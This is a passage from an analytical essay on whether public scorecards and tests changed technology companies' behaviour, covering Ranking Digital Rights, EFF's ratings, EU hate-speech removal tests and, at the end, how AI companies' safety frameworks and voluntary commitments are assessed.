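Most companies improved over the next few editions. Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Impact* reports that 17 of 22 companies had made positive changes by the 2018 index and 19 of 22 by 2019. The Spanish operator Telefónica raised its score from 33 to 57 between 2017 and 2019. RDR then added its harder questions on advertising and algorithms, so only the scores from 2020 onwards in the table below are comparable with each other.

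| Company | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica | 57 | 49 | 57 | 57 (2026) |
| Microsoft | 62 | 50 | 50 | 50 (2025) |
| Twitter, now X | 55 | 53 | 56 | 40 (2025) |
| Mail.Ru, now VK | 21 | 27 | 28 | 27 (2025) |

In the 2025 platform ranking, Microsoft came first with 50 percent, followed by Google's parent Alphabet with 49 and Meta with 47. Amazon and VK tied for last with 27. The leaders' scores had barely changed in five years. Microsoft had the same total in three editions in a row, and Google gained one point between 2020 and 2025.

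Ranking Digital Rights' (RDR) headline claims are less reliable than its data. RDR's *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025) says that, for the third time in a row, no company scored above 50 percent, but Twitter scored above 50 percent in both 2020 and 2022. It also says that two companies' total scores fell, while RDR's report card on VK says three did.

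Among telecom operators, the average score rose from 29 in 2022 to 34 in 2026, and nine of the 12 companies improved. Orange gained the most, nearly nine points. Telefónica, Vodafone and AT&T, the top three in 2022, became slightly less transparent.

The average score rose, but performance declined on some of the subjects that matter most to users. Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026) concludes that operators are less open about network shutdowns and government censorship demands than they were four years earlier. Only three of the 12 published any figures on orders to block websites or accounts, and only three promised to push back against improper shutdown orders.

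Much of the improvement came from governance. The Emirati operator e&, formerly Etisalat, gained more than 20 points in that category, which alone would have added about four points to its total score. A company can therefore raise its score by describing its committees, without telling customers any more about why they lost service.

Counts of companies that improved also need careful reading. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *10 Years of RDR*, all 12 telecom operators made improvements in 2022, but the organization later put the number that improved overall that year at nine. The larger figure evidently includes companies that got better in one respect and worse in others.

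### What companies published after a ranking

By January 2016, two months after the first index, Microsoft had published its first report with data on requests to restrict content. Facebook had also clarified that its report on government requests covered services such as Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp. Facebook's change was smaller, but it is better evidence of RDR's influence because the company had lost points for omitting this detail and had little other reason to add it then. Microsoft's report must have taken some time to prepare, so the company may have started on it before it saw its score.

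The evidence of RDR's influence is clearer for the African operator MTN. When MTN published its first transparency report, in time for the 2020 index, it cited RDR as a key source of the reporting standards it had followed. This is good evidence that RDR influenced the report's contents, but not that MTN would have published nothing otherwise. By 2026 MTN had risen to second among the telecom operators and was the only one that promised to notify users affected by a shutdown. But RDR also reports that MTN left the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2024 or 2025, so it gave up an outside check on its conduct even as its disclosure improved.

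Telefónica followed RDR's advice more closely than most companies. RDR says it carried out all three recommendations from its 2019 report card. After 2022, as RDR had asked, it began to state that it monitors employees' access to user information, and it promised not to take legal action against people who report security flaws. These changes match RDR's requests too closely to be a coincidence, so the company evidently reads the report card. But it may have monitored its employees for years before it said so.

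Telefónica also withdrew some promises. Ranking Digital Rights' *Telefónica, S.A* (2026) describes how the company replaced BSR with the consulting firm Deloitte for its human rights assessments. Telefónica also deleted a commitment to consider how enforcing its policies affects users' rights, and dropped its global promise of net neutrality, the principle that an operator should treat all internet traffic alike. It had already left GNI in 2022.

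In time for the 2020 index, the Russian company Mail.Ru, which owned the social network VKontakte, published a promise to respect users' freedom of expression and privacy. Its score rose 11.77 points on the indicators that RDR could compare with 2019. But it disclosed nothing about how it handled government censorship demands, even though Russian law did not prevent it from doing so, according to Ranking Digital Rights' report card, *Mail.Ru Group Limited* (2020). RDR's impact page lists Mail.Ru among the companies that released transparency reports on government demands that year, which seems to conflict with the report card's finding that it published no data on them.

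RDR found that the promise had disappeared from the policies in force on 1 November 2021. Mail.Ru had renamed itself VK the month before. The promise was already gone when Sogaz, an insurer held by the Russian state, bought the company in December. In September, VK had blocked the accounts of several former opposition leaders. It had planned to challenge court fines for leaving up videos that promoted protests, but then appeared to change its mind, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *VK Co Ltd* (2022).

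None of this is visible in VK's total score, which rose from 27 to 28. A human rights commitment adds at most 1.7 points to the total. Ranking Digital Rights was still urging VK in *VK Co Ltd* (2025) to restore what it had promised five years earlier.

### How X fell from first to seventh place

Twitter led the platform ranking in 2020 and 2022, mainly because it had detailed content rules and published more figures on their enforcement than other social networks did. But Ranking Digital Rights' *Twitter, Inc* (2022) mentions that Twitter was routinely criticized for applying its rules inconsistently, especially outside major Western markets. RDR also found no evidence that Twitter assessed how its rules or its targeted advertising affected human rights.

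On 25 April 2022, Twitter accepted a $44 billion bid from Elon Musk. Two days later, Ranking Digital Rights published its *2022 Big Tech Scorecard* and warned in the press release that the purchase "may threaten progress".

Musk took Twitter private, dissolved its board and cut spending on trust and safety, which covers writing and enforcing rules for users. The company eliminated its human rights team and disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, which it had used to consult outside groups. It then went two years without publishing a transparency report. In April 2023, during that gap, it published a short blog post with some figures on the content it had restricted in the first half of 2022, and said it would review its approach to transparency reports. It also removed many of the reports it had published since 2011.

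In 2025 X scored 40, down 14.62 points, and came seventh of 14. RDR reports that X's governance score fell "48%" to 9. If that means 48 points, as RDR's "15%" for the overall fall means points, governance accounts for about nine of the points X lost overall. X lost most of the rest because it stopped publishing some information about how it handles content and data.

X didn't get worse at everything. It came second on freedom of expression, behind ByteDance, because it still explained its content rules clearly. It also made its advertising rules easier to find and let some users encrypt their direct messages.

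Private ownership explains part of the sharp drop in governance. Private companies have fewer legal duties to report on how they are run, and ByteDance, which is also private, did badly on governance too. But private companies can still choose to disclose this information. Yahoo gained almost three points in 2022 after the private equity firm Apollo had bought it, according to Ranking Digital Rights.

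The change of owner also removed one of the main ways RDR's scores are supposed to influence companies. At a listed company, investors can use a low score to support a shareholder resolution. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Citing New Evidence of Backsliding by Tech Companies, Investors Reiterate Call* (2025) describes years of talks, based partly on RDR's findings, with 21 technology companies. After the takeover, Twitter had no public shareholders to vote on resolutions.

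X did publish one important document during this period, a report required by the Digital Services Act on the risks its service posed in the European Union. Twitter's transparency reports had been voluntary, so its new owner could stop publishing them without breaking an enforceable promise.

Few companies have dropped their commitments as openly as X. *Business and human rights in the United States*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's review of 54 American companies in five industries, found that core human rights policies stayed largely the same during 2025, while some policies on AI and content moderation changed. Meta, for example, announced in January 2025 that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme, starting in the United States, and it loosened its rules to allow some dehumanising language. Companies can easily make changes like these without withdrawing a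 general promise to respect human rights.

### Evidence about conduct

One of the few figures on conduct also concerns X. Ranking Digital Rights reported that the company fully complied with 80 percent of government demands for censorship and surveillance in the six months after the takeover, compared with 50 percent in the preceding year. This suggests that X became more compliant as it became less open, but some of the increase could be due to differences in which governments made demands and what they demanded, rather than a change in how the company treated a given request.

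In other cases, disclosure improved but there was evidence of bad conduct. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) reports that Alibaba improved its total score more than any other platform in 2025, partly by pledging to follow international human rights standards, and that South Korea fined Alibaba's shopping site AliExpress for mishandling user information. The fine doesn't prove that Alibaba's conduct got worse, because the problem may not have been new.

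In *Evaluating X* (2025), Human Rights in China worked with RDR and the free speech group ARTICLE 19 to examine how X moderates Chinese-language speech, using a method developed for campaign groups. It found that X, which had just come second for disclosure on freedom of expression, consistently enforced its rules too little in some cases and too much in others. Critics had made a similar complaint about Twitter in 2022, so the study can't show whether moderation became worse under Musk.

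RDR claims some influence over companies' conduct. It says a shareholder proposal at Alphabet helped inform the company's decision to end FLoC, a project for targeting advertisements. If so, RDR helped stop a product, not just improve a policy document. But it doesn't explain how it knows what persuaded Alphabet, and by its own account any influence it had came through shareholders.

### Other reasons for better scores

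RDR does not take credit for the largest recent gains. Alibaba's governance score rose by 21 points in 2025, Tencent's by nearly 15 and Baidu's by 11. *Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency* (Zhang, 2025) attributes these gains to pressure from investors and regulators. From 2020 the Chinese government cracked down on the country's technology companies, which had lost more than $1 trillion in market value by August 2023. The US financial regulator threatened to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges if they did not give it access to their financial records. Foreign investors were leaving, so the companies had good reason to publish more about how they were run.

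Zhang was writing for RDR and had reason to credit its index, which makes this account more believable. RDR may still have played a small part, since Alibaba and Baidu commented on its preliminary results for the first time in 2025. One of the pressures Zhang describes was also a rating change, in which the ratings agency Sustainalytics downgraded Tencent and Baidu in 2022 over their role in Chinese censorship. Dozens of investors then sold more than $1 billion of Tencent shares. Ratings can evidently matter a great deal to a company when investors trade on them.

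None of the three companies used the occasion to explain how it responds to government demands for censorship or user data. Investors who want to know whether a company is well run may be satisfied with a description of its board, and the Chinese government would probably not welcome further disclosure.

European law is another likely cause. In an interview with DW Akademie (2018), MacKinnon said that many of the changes companies had made over the past year were direct responses to RDR. But she also said that many of the disclosures RDR looked for were very similar to those in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Every platform with users around the world, she said, was changing its practices because of the GDPR. A company that explained its data collection more clearly in 2018 or 2019 could have been responding to either RDR or the GDPR.

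RDR suggests a similar explanation for the telecom operators' progress in 2026. They improved most in board oversight, risk management and data governance, which an EU directive on sustainability reporting had required companies to describe. The EU loosened these requirements in early 2026, so later editions may show whether the gains last under the looser rules.

Membership in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) may also have contributed. GNI's *2018 Corporate Accountability Index Highlights Good Practices by GNI Companies* (2018) reports that GNI members took the top four places among internet companies and three of the top four among telecom operators in 2018, and that its telecom members improved more than their competitors. It is just as possible that companies already willing to be open were more likely to join.

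These rival explanations are weakest where only RDR had asked for the change a company made. Facebook's clarification and MTN's citation are convincing for that reason, though both are small. More people have usually asked for bigger changes, which makes it harder to tell whose request led to them.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's star ratings

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which left GNI in 2013, ran a simpler rating called *Who Has Your Back?* from 2011 to 2019. For most of that time it gave American companies stars for their published policies on government demands for user data, such as requiring a warrant before handing over messages, publishing transparency reports, and telling users about the demands. The 2018 and 2019 editions dealt mainly with the removal of posts and accounts, so they do not continue the earlier series.

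Companies adopted these practices remarkably quickly.

| Practice | 2011 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing transparency reports | No figure | 20 of 26 | At least 23 of 24 |
| Meeting all of EFF's basic standards | None | No figure | 23 of 24 |
| Promising to tell users about demands | No figure | 20 of 26 | 15 of 24, under a stricter rule |

EFF's basic standards in 2015 were a warrant requirement, a transparency report and a published guide for law enforcement. In 2011 EFF did not yet rate the warrant requirement, but no company met both of the other two standards. Facebook rose from one star in 2011 to six in 2014, and Apple rose from one to six in a single year.

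It is hard to credit EFF with all of this, because Edward Snowden's leaks began in June 2013, between the third and fourth editions. EFF itself judged in *Who Has Your Back?* (2014) that companies had probably changed their policies in reaction to the leaks, because they needed to regain users' trust. In *Who Has Your Back?* (2015), it wrote that it was "proud of the role our annual report played". Both the leaks and the report may have contributed, but the ratings alone can't show how much of the change each caused.

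In 2014, EFF rated 18 companies that it had also rated the year before and eight that it had never rated. Twelve of the 18 earned every star except, in some cases, the one for fighting the government in court, which a company can earn only if it has had a reason to go to court. Three of the eight new companies did the same. The comparison is rough, but the difference is what one would expect if ratings helped.

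But the numbers are so small that, if previous ratings made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the older group would still appear about 17 percent of the time. The newcomers were also different kinds of company, including the nonprofit Internet Archive and the messaging app Wickr, whose main selling point was secure communication. Several of them scored well at the first attempt, which suggests that good policies were spreading through the industry by other routes.

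Changes in the list of companies also affected the rates. Six companies had no transparency report in 2014. By 2015, four of them (Adobe, Amazon, Snapchat and Wikimedia) had published one, which helped raise the share of companies with a report to 23 of 24. The other two, Foursquare and Myspace, were no longer on EFF's list and might have lowered that share if they had stayed.

EFF then tightened one of its rules, which provides a slightly better test. It told companies more than a year ahead that they would have to promise to notify users in advance, or afterward if an emergency or gag order prevented that. Fifteen of 24 companies met the new rule, while Google and Twitter lost the star they had held under the old one. EFF doesn't say how many of the 15 changed their policies because of the warning. WhatsApp, which had a year's notice that EFF would rate it, earned credit only for its parent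 company's stance on encryption.

Yahoo is the clearest example of why a high star rating is not proof of good conduct. It earned all six stars in 2014, including one for its long fight against a secret surveillance demand, and every available star in 2015, the year it reportedly scanned email. EFF had said in 2014 that its criteria "cannot and do not evaluate secret surveillance".

### Replies to Access Now and the 2018 evaluation

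After several editions of the RDR index, Access Now has written to every ranked company, asking each for one improvement. The replies give some idea of how seriously companies take the results.

| Index | Companies contacted | Public replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 22 | More than half |
| 2019 | 24 | 10 |
| 2022 | 14 | 5 |
| 2025 | 14 | 2 |

The 2019 figures come from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Stepping up to the challenge*, and the 2022 figures from Oribhabor's *Access Now calls on 14 big tech companies* (2022). Access Now reports that only Meta and Microsoft had answered the latest letters by 20 October 2025. The steep decline may partly reflect a change in the companies included, since the first two rounds covered telecom operators and the last two did not. The counts also stop at different dates and may miss later replies.

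A reply doesn't necessarily lead to a change. VK replied in 2022 but still had not restored its human rights commitment by 2025, when Access Now asked it to. Twitter, then ranked first, did not respond to a separate invitation to comment in September 2022, a few weeks before Musk took over, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Twitter did not respond to Ranking Digital Rights Scorecard 2022*. In 2025 Meta mostly described how users could already complain. Microsoft said it had commissioned an outside review of its human rights risks and promised to share a summary.

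Some companies deal with RDR directly instead. In 2022, every platform except Google and the three Chinese companies commented on its preliminary results. Commenting may be the more useful approach, because it can raise a company's score.

The only known external evaluation of RDR took place in the summer of 2018. An independent evaluator interviewed 12 company representatives, eight of whom confirmed that their companies had made changes to better fit RDR's indicators. Representatives of four unranked companies said that the index had influenced their policies or disclosures, or that they would probably use it within three years. RDR's summary does not specify whether these four were among the 12.

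These interviews are the most direct evidence that RDR causes changes, because the interviewees were in a position to know, but the evidence is still limited. Staff who agree to be interviewed are likely to be the ones who work with RDR and value it, and those who want a bigger human rights budget have a reason to say that outside rankings matter. RDR also published only a short summary of the results and does not name the evaluator. Changing a policy to fit an indicator changes what a company discloses, and the summary doesn't report whether the evaluator asked about conduct.

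### Studies with comparison groups

Researchers have studied the effects of ratings more rigorously in other industries. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) examined environmental ratings that helped investors choose socially responsible companies. The rating agency had expanded its coverage, so some companies received their first rating without choosing to be rated. Chatterji and Toffel compared how the companies' toxic chemical emissions changed.

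Companies with poor ratings later improved more than companies with better ratings or none. They improved most where the changes were cheap or where they had more to gain. Both conditions fit what RDR has seen. Publishing a privacy policy, which MacKinnon called "low-hanging fruit", costs little, but explaining what a company does with its users' data may drive some of them away.

Unlike anything in RDR's record, the study included unrated companies, which show what might have happened without a rating, and measured pollution separately from the rating itself. But companies did not receive good or bad ratings at random, and the worst polluters might have improved anyway because they had the most room to do so. The emissions figures also came from the companies, and although the law required them to report, the pollution audits in Gujarat show how misleading such figures can be.

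Restaurant hygiene grades show why the choice of comparison group matters. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their inspection grades in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie 2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California. For years this finding was among the best-known evidence that public grades change conduct.

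In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the finding that hygiene grades reduced illness and found that it did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced. Illness later fell in neighbouring counties too, although they had not changed their grading. The outbreak had made illness unusually high in the years before grading, so the return to normal looked like an effect of the grades.

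Comparing technology companies' policies before and after 2013 can't by itself separate the effect of being scored from the effect of Snowden's leaks that year. Adding a comparison group of unrated companies would help only if the leaks put about as much pressure on them as on the rated companies.

ByteDance allows a limited comparison of this kind for RDR. It first entered the ranking in 2025 and came sixth, ahead of eight companies, most of which RDR had been scoring for years. Its service TikTok also did better on freedom of expression than almost any other service. ByteDance had evidently reached that level before RDR scored it, perhaps because American politicians were threatening to ban TikTok, or because it copied its competitors' policies after RDR had pushed them to improve.

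One company's example can't show whether being ranked caused it to change. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) could learn more by privately scoring a dozen unranked companies alongside each edition of its ranking and comparing their progress with that of the ranked ones. This would add a good deal of work for a small team, but it would need no cooperation from the companies.

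## How Europe tested whether platforms removed hate speech

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation mostly rated what companies published. In 2016 the European Commission, the EU's executive, began organising tests of what companies did. Campaign groups reported hate speech to social media platforms and recorded what happened. The groups needed no access to company files, because anyone with an account can report a post and see whether it disappears.

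### The code and the test

On 31 May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission on a voluntary code of conduct. In the Commission's *Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016), they promised to review most valid notices (users' reports of illegal posts) in less than 24 hours and to remove the content "if necessary". Instagram, TikTok and six other services had joined by 2022, according to the Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*. Because the promise contains a number and a deadline, it is much easier to test than the good-faith standard of the Global Network Initiative (GNI).

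In each round, organisations such as the French anti-racism group LICRA spent about six weeks looking for posts they judged illegal under their own country's criminal law. They reported the posts, often while posing as ordinary users, and recorded whether the company removed each one, how long it took and whether it replied. If a company ignored a notice, some groups could resend it as trusted flaggers, a status platforms give to selected organisations along with a separate reporting channel. The Commission then published the totals. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, traces much of this method to earlier tests by the German group jugendschutz.net.

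| Testing period | Notices | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28.2% |
| Mar–May 2017 | 2,575 | 51.4% | 59.1% |
| Nov–Dec 2017 | 2,982 | 81.7% | 70% |
| Nov–Dec 2018 | 4,392 | 88.9% | 71.7% |
| Nov–Dec 2019 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% |
| Mar–Apr 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% |
| Mar–May 2022 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The removal rate peaked in late 2018, slightly above the 71 percent recorded in the 2019 test. The European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) gives 71 percent as the peak and dates it to 2020, the year the Commission published the 2019 results.

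### The rise and the fall

Part of the early rise could have come from a change of testers, who grew from 12 organisations in nine countries in the first round to 34 in 24 countries in the second. But in Italy, the national anti-discrimination office sent all the notices in both rounds, and platforms removed 3.6 percent of the posts it reported in the first and 81.7 percent in the second, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2017). In Austria, which also had a single tester, the rate rose from 11.4 to 76.1 percent. New testers can't explain those jumps, though the two organisations may have picked clearer cases the second time or used trusted channels more. The German government was also pressing the same companies to remove hate speech in 2016, so the code may not have caused the whole rise.

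The test also showed that some companies were breaking their promise. In the spring of 2017, YouTube reviewed only 42.6 percent of notices within 24 hours, and Twitter only 39 percent. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2018) reports that every tested company met the target by the end of that year. GNI's assessments have never publicly shown a company failing and then improving in this way.

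Removal rates differed a great deal between platforms.

| Percent removed | 2016 | Spring 2017 | Late 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 28.3 | 66.5 | 79.8 | 82.4 | 87.6 | 70.2 | 69.1 |
| YouTube | 48.5 | 66.0 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 79.7 | 58.8 | 90.4 |
| Twitter | 19.1 | 37.4 | 45.7 | 43.5 | 35.9 | 49.8 | 45.4 |
| Instagram | – | – | – | 70.6 | 42.0 | 66.2 | 58.4 |
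| TikTok | – | – | – | – | – | 80.1 | 60.2 |

Twitter had the lowest rate of these platforms in every round, yet it led RDR's platform ranking in 2020 and 2022. Both results can be true because RDR scored only what Twitter published. Its RDR score therefore provided little evidence of whether Twitter would act on a report of hate speech.

The later fall in the overall removal rate was mostly real. About a third of it came from a change in how the notices were divided among platforms. YouTube, which had a high removal rate, received 20 percent of the notices in 2018 but only 12 percent in 2022. With the 2018 proportions, the 2022 removal rate would have been two or three points higher. Chance explains little of the fall, because a random sample of this size would put the rate within two points of the true figure, unlike the eight cases in a GNI assessment. However, the samples were not random,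 and the Commission cautions that they are not statistically representative.

The 24-hour figures are harder to trust. In 2021 YouTube removed 58.8 percent of the reported posts and replied to 7.3 percent of the notices, so testers could have seen a response to at most 66 percent of notices. Yet the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021) reports that YouTube assessed 88.8 percent within 24 hours. The Commission may have left out notices that got no response, or relied on company data, but it doesn't explain the figure. A prompt review also counts in the company's favour even if the post stays up.

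### What companies knew about the dates

The Commission told companies roughly when each test would take place, but not the exact dates. Several testers told Michalon that platforms could work out the dates from unusual patterns of reports. One said that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments during a test. A Commission official conceded that companies probably knew when a test was under way but doubted that knowing this changed how they handled hate speech.

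In 2022 Michalon asked the testing groups how accurately the official results represented platforms' usual conduct. The 23 valid answers averaged 2.74 out of 5, almost the same as in 2019. These groups campaign against hate speech and may be biased against platforms, but some also ran their own tests outside the official periods. Members of sCAN, a project led by LICRA, took part in two official rounds and ran two tests of their own in 2019 and 2020. With few exceptions, platforms removed a larger share of reported posts within 24 hours during the official rounds than during sCAN's own tests.

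This is fairly good evidence that the official results overstated the companies' performance, because the same project collected both sets of data. It does not show by how much, since the unofficial tests ran later and conditions may have changed. Other unofficial tests covered only about five countries at a time, a limitation because platforms treated countries very differently. In one such test, platforms assessed 98 percent of the posts reported in Estonia and Slovakia and 2 percent of those reported in Romania.

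The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinated many of the testers, began continuous monitoring with 21 other groups in January 2023. According to Michalon, most companies fell well short of the code in 2023 and 2024. INACH's *Fact sheet No. 10* reports that Facebook and Instagram became more responsive during a period that overlapped with an unofficial test. That could be a coincidence, or the companies may have noticed the extra reports. Spreading the same number of notices over a whole year would make a test harder to detect and more like the unannounced visits in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

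### Ordinary users and trusted flaggers

For most rounds the Commission published only the difference between the removal rates for trusted and ordinary notices. Readers can calculate both rates from that difference, the overall rate and the number of notices sent through each channel. In 2022, for example, the overall rate was 63.6 percent, 24 percent of notices went through trusted channels and the difference was 25.4 points, so the rate for ordinary notices was 63.6 − 0.24 × 25.4, or about 58 percent.

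| Testing period | Ordinary notices removed | Trusted notices removed |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2017 | 57% | 66% |
| Late 2017 | 66% | 76% |
| 2018 | 70% | 75% |
| 2021 | 59% | 72% |
| 2022 | 58% | 83% |

Between 2018 and 2022, the removal rate fell by 12 percentage points for ordinary notices and rose by eight for trusted ones. By 2022, platforms were removing about the same share of what ordinary users reported as in the spring of 2017. The overall rate fell by only eight points, so it understated the decline for ordinary users by about a third.

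The comparison has a flaw, because groups often used the trusted channel to resend notices that a company had ignored. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) acknowledges this but doesn't explain how the Commission counted those posts. The resent notices could have been the most useful data. If a post stays up after an ordinary notice and comes down after a trusted one, either the channel or the second review led to its removal. The Commission did not publish results for these pairs of notices.

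### Who decided what was illegal

The groups decided for themselves which posts were illegal, without a court ruling, and companies sometimes disagreed. In 2022 Facebook disputed 15.5 percent of the cases, Instagram 16.4 percent and YouTube 3 percent. Facebook left up about 31 percent of the reported posts that year. Even if it was right about every case it disputed and left all of those posts up, it also left up about 15 percent of the reported posts without disputing them.

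Companies also checked notices against their own rules first and turned to national law only where necessary. A removal therefore does not prove that a post was illegal, and a company could improve its removal rate by deleting lawful speech. Kuczerawy, one of the critics Michalon cites, asked in 2017 whether the code was an example of "state interference by proxy". The concern is that a government can get speech removed through a private company without proving in court that the speech is illegal. Access Now and the digital rights network EDRi protested in 2016 that the Commission and the companies were drafting the code without civil society.

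The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2019) called a removal rate of 72 percent satisfactory because some of the reported content might be lawful. But the Commission never set a correct rate, and in 2022 it described a lower rate as a disappointment, although in principle the fall could mean that companies had become more careful about lawful speech.

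The Commission's own figures make that explanation unlikely. Between 2018 and 2022, the removal rate for posts calling for murder or violence against a group fell from 85.5 to 69.6 percent. The rate for posts that used defamatory words or pictures, where the law is usually less clear, barely changed, from 58.5 to 59.1 percent. If companies had become more careful, they should have left up more of the doubtful posts and kept removing the violent ones.

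A test could measure both how often platforms leave up illegal posts and how often they delete lawful ones if it included posts that are offensive but lawful. Independent lawyers would classify all the posts before testers reported them. A company that deleted everything would score 100 percent on the illegal posts and zero on the lawful ones. But testers would be asking companies to remove real people's lawful speech, so they would need to withdraw those notices quickly and have any deleted posts restored.

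### From a voluntary code to the Digital Services Act

The Commission cancelled the official rounds in 2023 and 2024 while it renegotiated the code with the companies, and had INACH organise unofficial tests in both years instead. It told Michalon that it cancelled the rounds because of the revision, while a member of one testing group thought it wanted to avoid putting extra pressure on companies during the talks. The testing groups had asked to join the negotiations, but the Commission and the companies kept them out.

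On 20 January 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services endorsed the revised code under the Digital Services Act. Twelve services had signed it. The act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and following the code can count as an appropriate way to do so, according to the European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025). Seven of the signatories, including Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube, have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and must have independent auditors check every year whether they keep the code's commitments. The other five, such as Twitch, are not required to have these audits.

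Companies still choose whether to sign, but if one of the largest platforms breaks the code, it now weakens its case that it is obeying the Digital Services Act. The revised code also commits companies to taking part in the tests and sets a target of reviewing at least 50 percent of notices within 24 hours. That target is low, since the companies' average had been above it in every round since spring 2017.

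### The first results under the revised code

The first test under the revised code ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), 41 organisations in 24 countries sent 3,356 notices, and platforms removed 60.6 percent of the content and reviewed 57.7 percent of the notices within 24 hours. Szczepanski's *Online Hate Moderation* (2026) describes this as a slight decline from 2022. But the European Commission warns in *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) that the method has changed too much for such comparisons.

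The Commission concluded that the platforms had kept their promise to review most notices within 24 hours. For YouTube, that is hard to reconcile with INACH (2026), which analysed more than 2,000 cases from the same exercise. It found that YouTube had reviewed only 20 percent of notices within 24 hours and gave no sign of having reviewed another 74 percent. The two analyses did not use exactly the same cases and may have treated unanswered notices differently.

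Every tested platform except X considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken, which is another reason for caution. Of the 362 notices sent to TikTok, only 241 counted as valid. The Commission attributes many of the errors to testers who used the wrong reporting channel. Leaving those cases out is fair to the companies, but an ordinary user could make the same mistake and would also get no result.

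In INACH's data, Facebook removed 35 percent of the content that trusted partners reported and 60 percent of what ordinary users reported. On Instagram, the rates were 17 and 39 percent. Platforms usually remove more of what trusted partners report, and misdirected notices may partly explain the reversal. The Slovak group digiQ found the usual pattern in its own monitoring that year. According to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, expert channels led to the removal of over 85 percent of illegal content, while Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess ordinary notices. TikTok took a median of half an hour but left nearly 80 percent of the content up.

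Platforms also increasingly restrict posts without removing them. INACH's members found that X and YouTube sometimes hid a post only in the country where someone had reported it, and that Meta often made posts less visible. INACH criticises both practices as hard to monitor. But hate speech laws differ between countries, so hiding a post only where it is illegal can protect lawful speech elsewhere. Microsoft took the same approach to censored Chinese blogs in 2006. Monitors who record only whether a post was removed cannot properly credit platforms for this approach.

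Under the Digital Services Act, users can also take disputes with platforms to Appeals Centre Europe, which received more than 24,000 in the year to March 2026, according to Davies (2026). Its decisions could provide an independent judgement to help settle cases that testers and companies dispute. However, users choose which cases to bring, so these cases are not a fair sample of what platforms do.

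Spain's public observatory on racism now publishes results every month. Digital Watch's *Spain reports higher removal of online hate speech content* reports that platforms removed 56 percent of the content the observatory reported to them in April 2026 and 65 percent in May. This nine-point rise in one month is larger than the fall in the removal rate the Commission measured between 2018 and 2022, so a single six-week test may be a poor guide to the rest of the year.

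## Scoring AI companies' safety frameworks from public documents

Outsiders can test how a platform handles a reported post, but they cannot watch an AI company decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Most checks on AI companies' safety promises therefore resemble those of Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), with researchers reading and scoring what the companies publish. Much of this material consists of safety frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

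### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework consists mostly of promises that the company will add safeguards or stop if tests show that a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, is a fairly complete example. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises it alongside those of OpenAI's competitors. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

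- **Risk thresholds.** OpenAI wants to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
- **Tests.** Staff test whether a model has reached a threshold and report the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group.
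- **Safeguards.** A model that reaches High needs stronger security and protection against misuse.
- **Conditions for stopping.** At Critical, OpenAI's requirements include halting development.
- **Governance.** The advisory group makes recommendations, executives decide, and a committee of the board can reverse their decision.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares 12 safety frameworks from AI companies. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, eight include conditions for halting development, and all 12 include a policy on updating the framework.

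The promises also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish reports on the risks of its models "every 3 to 6 months". Anyone can check the dates, though a report published on time could still be wrong. In its framework from the same month, Google DeepMind promises to keep looking for other kinds of severe risk and to "update our approach as appropriate". Google decides what is appropriate, so an outsider would find it hard to show that it had broken this promise.

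### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, meaning that people inside and outside the company would attack them to find dangers. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Other commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws and public reports on what models can and cannot do. The companies did not agree on what test result should stop them from releasing a model.

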